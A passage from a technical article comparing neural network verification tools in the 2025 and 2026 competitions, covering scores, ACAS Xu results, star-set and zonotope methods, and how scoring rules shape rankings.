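| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds and splitting | 1,566.9 (1) | 2,575 | 2,344.0 (1) | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture of methods | Not entered | | 2,278.6 (2) | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes and splitting | 1,228.4 (3) | 2,092 | 1,813.6 (3) | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | Logic solver and bounds | 1,430.2 (2) | 2,437 | 1,725.5 (4) | 2,637 |
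| NNV | Stars | 796.4 (5) | 1,101 | 1,149.5 (5) | 1,991 |
| CORA | Zonotopes and splitting | 987.2 (4) | 1,872 | 1,055.5 (6) | 1,776 |
| n2v | Stars | Not entered | | 984.5 (8) | 1,677 |
| nnenum | Stars | 740.3 (6) | 1,596 | 489.3 (11) | 1,378 |

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 instances, NNV 59% and nnenum 41%. PyRAT, which uses several kinds of zonotope, placed highest among the tools built mainly on one of the sets compared here.

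The lower rankings depend heavily on the rules. In 2025, nnenum solved 495 more instances than NNV but scored lower, because it entered 11 benchmarks and NNV entered 15. The two tools also swap places if the organizers accept counterexamples that miss a violation by up to 0.000001. Under that rule, 19 of NNV's proofs count as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues considered this tolerance because rounding can make the same counterexample succeed on one machine and fail on another.

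CORA also did better against NNV in 2026 than its ranking suggests. On the 12 benchmarks where both tools have results, CORA solved 1,762 instances and NNV solved 1,677. NNV finished ahead because it scored on seven other benchmarks, while CORA scored on only one other.

In 2026, nnenum received 58 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, 54 of them on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. Without the penalties, it would have scored about 617 and still placed 11th.

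### What the leading tools use instead of sets

α,β-CROWN doesn't store the set of values at each layer. It starts from the quantity it needs to bound and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with a linear upper or lower bound until only the network's inputs remain. Over an input box, the maximum of a linear function takes only a sum.

The diamond from earlier shows how this works. Both neurons range over [-2, 2], so each output satisfies y ≤ ½(x + 2). Adding the two bounds gives

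y_1 + y_2 ≤ 2 + ½(x_1 + x_2) = 2 + α_1 ≤ 3

The DeepZ octagon gives the same upper bound. For lower bounds, y ≥ sx is valid for any slope s between 0 and 1. DeepZ uses a slope of ½ here, so its lower bound on y_1 is -1. A slope of 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. A zonotope has to fix one slope and use it for every later bound, whereas α,β-CROWN can choose new slopes for each bound and improve them by gradient ascent.

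The tool handles splits with the same kind of multipliers that certified a star's linear program (LP) earlier. Since any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, the tool can improve them step by step and stop when the bound is good enough. A GPU can do this for many pieces at once. The tool still uses the constraints that a star would store, but it replaces most exact LP solutions with quick approximate ones. For smaller networks, it also uses an exact solver for mixed-integer programs, which are LPs with some whole-number variables.

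NeuralSAT combines bounds with a logic solver that learns from failed combinations of neuron signs. Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes, stars and mixed-integer programming with splitting on a GPU.

### ACAS Xu and other networks with few inputs

The 2026 competition ran all ten ACAS Xu properties, 186 instances in total, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The leading tools proved 139 and found violations in the other 47.

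| Tool | Proved, out of 139 | Violations found, out of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT | 139 | 47 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without splitting.

The results for nnenum agree with the earlier experiments. Stars work well with five inputs, and nnenum proved every safe instance without a GPU. It received one penalty, on an instance with a violation.

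Zonotopes did much better than in 2019, when a single pass with them proved only 5 of 17 properties. CORA and PyRAT recovered almost all the lost precision by also splitting the problem when the first zonotope is too loose. Both were also fast. On the first 45 instances, all safe, PyRAT took 1 to 3 seconds and CORA took 2 to 8. nnenum took 1 to 78 seconds, though it ran on a server without a GPU.

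NNV solved 44 of these instances, taking between 19 and 98 seconds on each. It was usually slower than nnenum, but it was faster on the two that took nnenum longest (35 seconds against nnenum's 78, and 38 against 62). The ratios of up to 143 in the 2020 comparison were for exact analysis in both tools, so they don't apply to NNV's competition entry, which tries over-approximation first.

Having few inputs isn't always enough. The next table gives the number of instances each tool solved on four other benchmarks.

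| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| TLL Verify Bench, lattice networks | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 31 | 20 | 14 |
| Cersyve, safety certificates | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU, drone stability | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 | Not entered | 9 | Not entered |

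The Cersyve properties cover the whole range of states a system can be in, and a large input set can produce very many pieces, as property 7 of ACAS Xu did for nnenum. The lattice networks have only two inputs but up to 67 million parameters. On LSNC-ReLU, PyRAT and NNV found some violations but proved no properties, so zonotopes with splitting can also fail on that benchmark.

On image networks, the competition results support Bak and colleagues' advice against enumerating paths. For example, nnenum solved 22 of 180 instances on a benchmark of image classifiers with 250 neurons per layer, while α,β-CROWN solved 152. NNV did better on two larger image benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where it reported 173 proofs to PyRAT's 163. But NNV's entry also includes a sampling method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so we can't credit all of its proofs to star sets.

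### NNV's sequence of methods

The NNV team adjusts its settings for each benchmark, but its entries generally follow the same sequence:

1. Run the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a violation.
2. Try a relaxed star, which solves LPs for only some of the neuron bounds and uses quick estimates for the rest.
3. Try a tighter single star, with the zonotope pre-filter to avoid unnecessary LPs.
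4. Use exact stars if the network is small enough and time allows.

This is close to the order the 2019 running times suggested, with fast but loose methods before slow but exact ones. *NNV3* measures the star methods separately on 20 instances each of ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4, with a limit of 15 minutes per instance.

| Method | Property 3 solved | Mean seconds | Property 4 solved | Mean seconds |
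|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed star | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Approximate star | 13 | 0.7 | 12 | 0.9 |
| Exact stars | 11 | 58 | 12 | 84 |

The relaxed star proved only one instance of each property. On a separate benchmark of 50 reinforcement-learning instances, it solved 46, as many as the approximate star, in a little over half the time. Trying the relaxed star first adds very little time even when it fails.

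Exact stars timed out on nine instances of property 3, and the mean times must exclude such runs. In the 2020 comparison, NNV's published times for all 45 instances of this property totaled only 1,740 seconds. The new timeouts are therefore probably due more to the settings of this test, such as the number of parallel processes, than to a limit of exact stars.

### What star-based tools are used for now

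NNV still includes the polytopes and zonotopes from its first version, but every set type added in the latest version is a form of star. One of these, VolumeStar, represents videos and three-dimensional medical images. For a video, the centre is the original video, and each generator is an array of the same size that describes one way the pixels can change. In a test on short videos of handwritten digits, NNV used VolumeStar to prove that the classification was robust in 7 of 10 cases, taking an average of about 36 seconds per video.

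GraphStar handles networks that operate on graphs, such as models of a power grid. It stores the connections between nodes alongside a star for the uncertain values at the nodes and edges. It computes the affine steps that pass information between nodes exactly, but must over-approximate ReLU.

NNV also uses stars to check fairness, for instance whether changing only a sensitive attribute can change a prediction about someone's income. On two small networks trained on census data, it certified this kind of fairness for 87% and 89% of the people tested.

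The probabilistic method also returns an ordinary star, so NNV can test it against the unsafe set with the same code, but that star may miss some real outputs. In a test on an object detector, NNV used 9,230 samples per property to obtain a set that contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs, with 99.9% confidence. *NNV3* presents these tests as demonstrations of feasibility. The tool does not yet support networks with attention, the mechanism used in language models.

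### What a ranking says about a representation

The same researchers can get very different results with stars in different programs. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak worked on both nnenum, which finished 11th in 2026, and Vibecheck, which finished 2nd. Vibecheck still includes stars, but it adds GPU-based splitting and supports many more kinds of network. Its authors wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A single group also wrote both NNV and its Python successor n2v, but n2v solved 59 fewer ACAS Xu instances than NNV. These gaps reflect software engineering, hardware and choice of methods at least as much as the set representation.

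Unproven claims of safety also affect the scores. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and reports a property as true if the sampled outputs stay within the safe range. Its team acknowledges that this is unsound, but SobolBox earned points for 115 of the 139 safe ACAS Xu instances. On a benchmark of vision transformers, ACT claimed to prove all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks and α,β-CROWN's score for the benchmark fell to 61.5, although the results don't establish whether ACT was right.

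No tool in either year was described as using halfspace polytopes as its main representation. This is consistent with the poor results for polytopes in 2019, but it is weak evidence against them, since a well-optimized polytope program might do better than the old one.

The competition also gives no credit for the extra information that exact stars provide. A tool that returns every input that violates a property earns the same 10 points as one that finds a single such input by random sampling.
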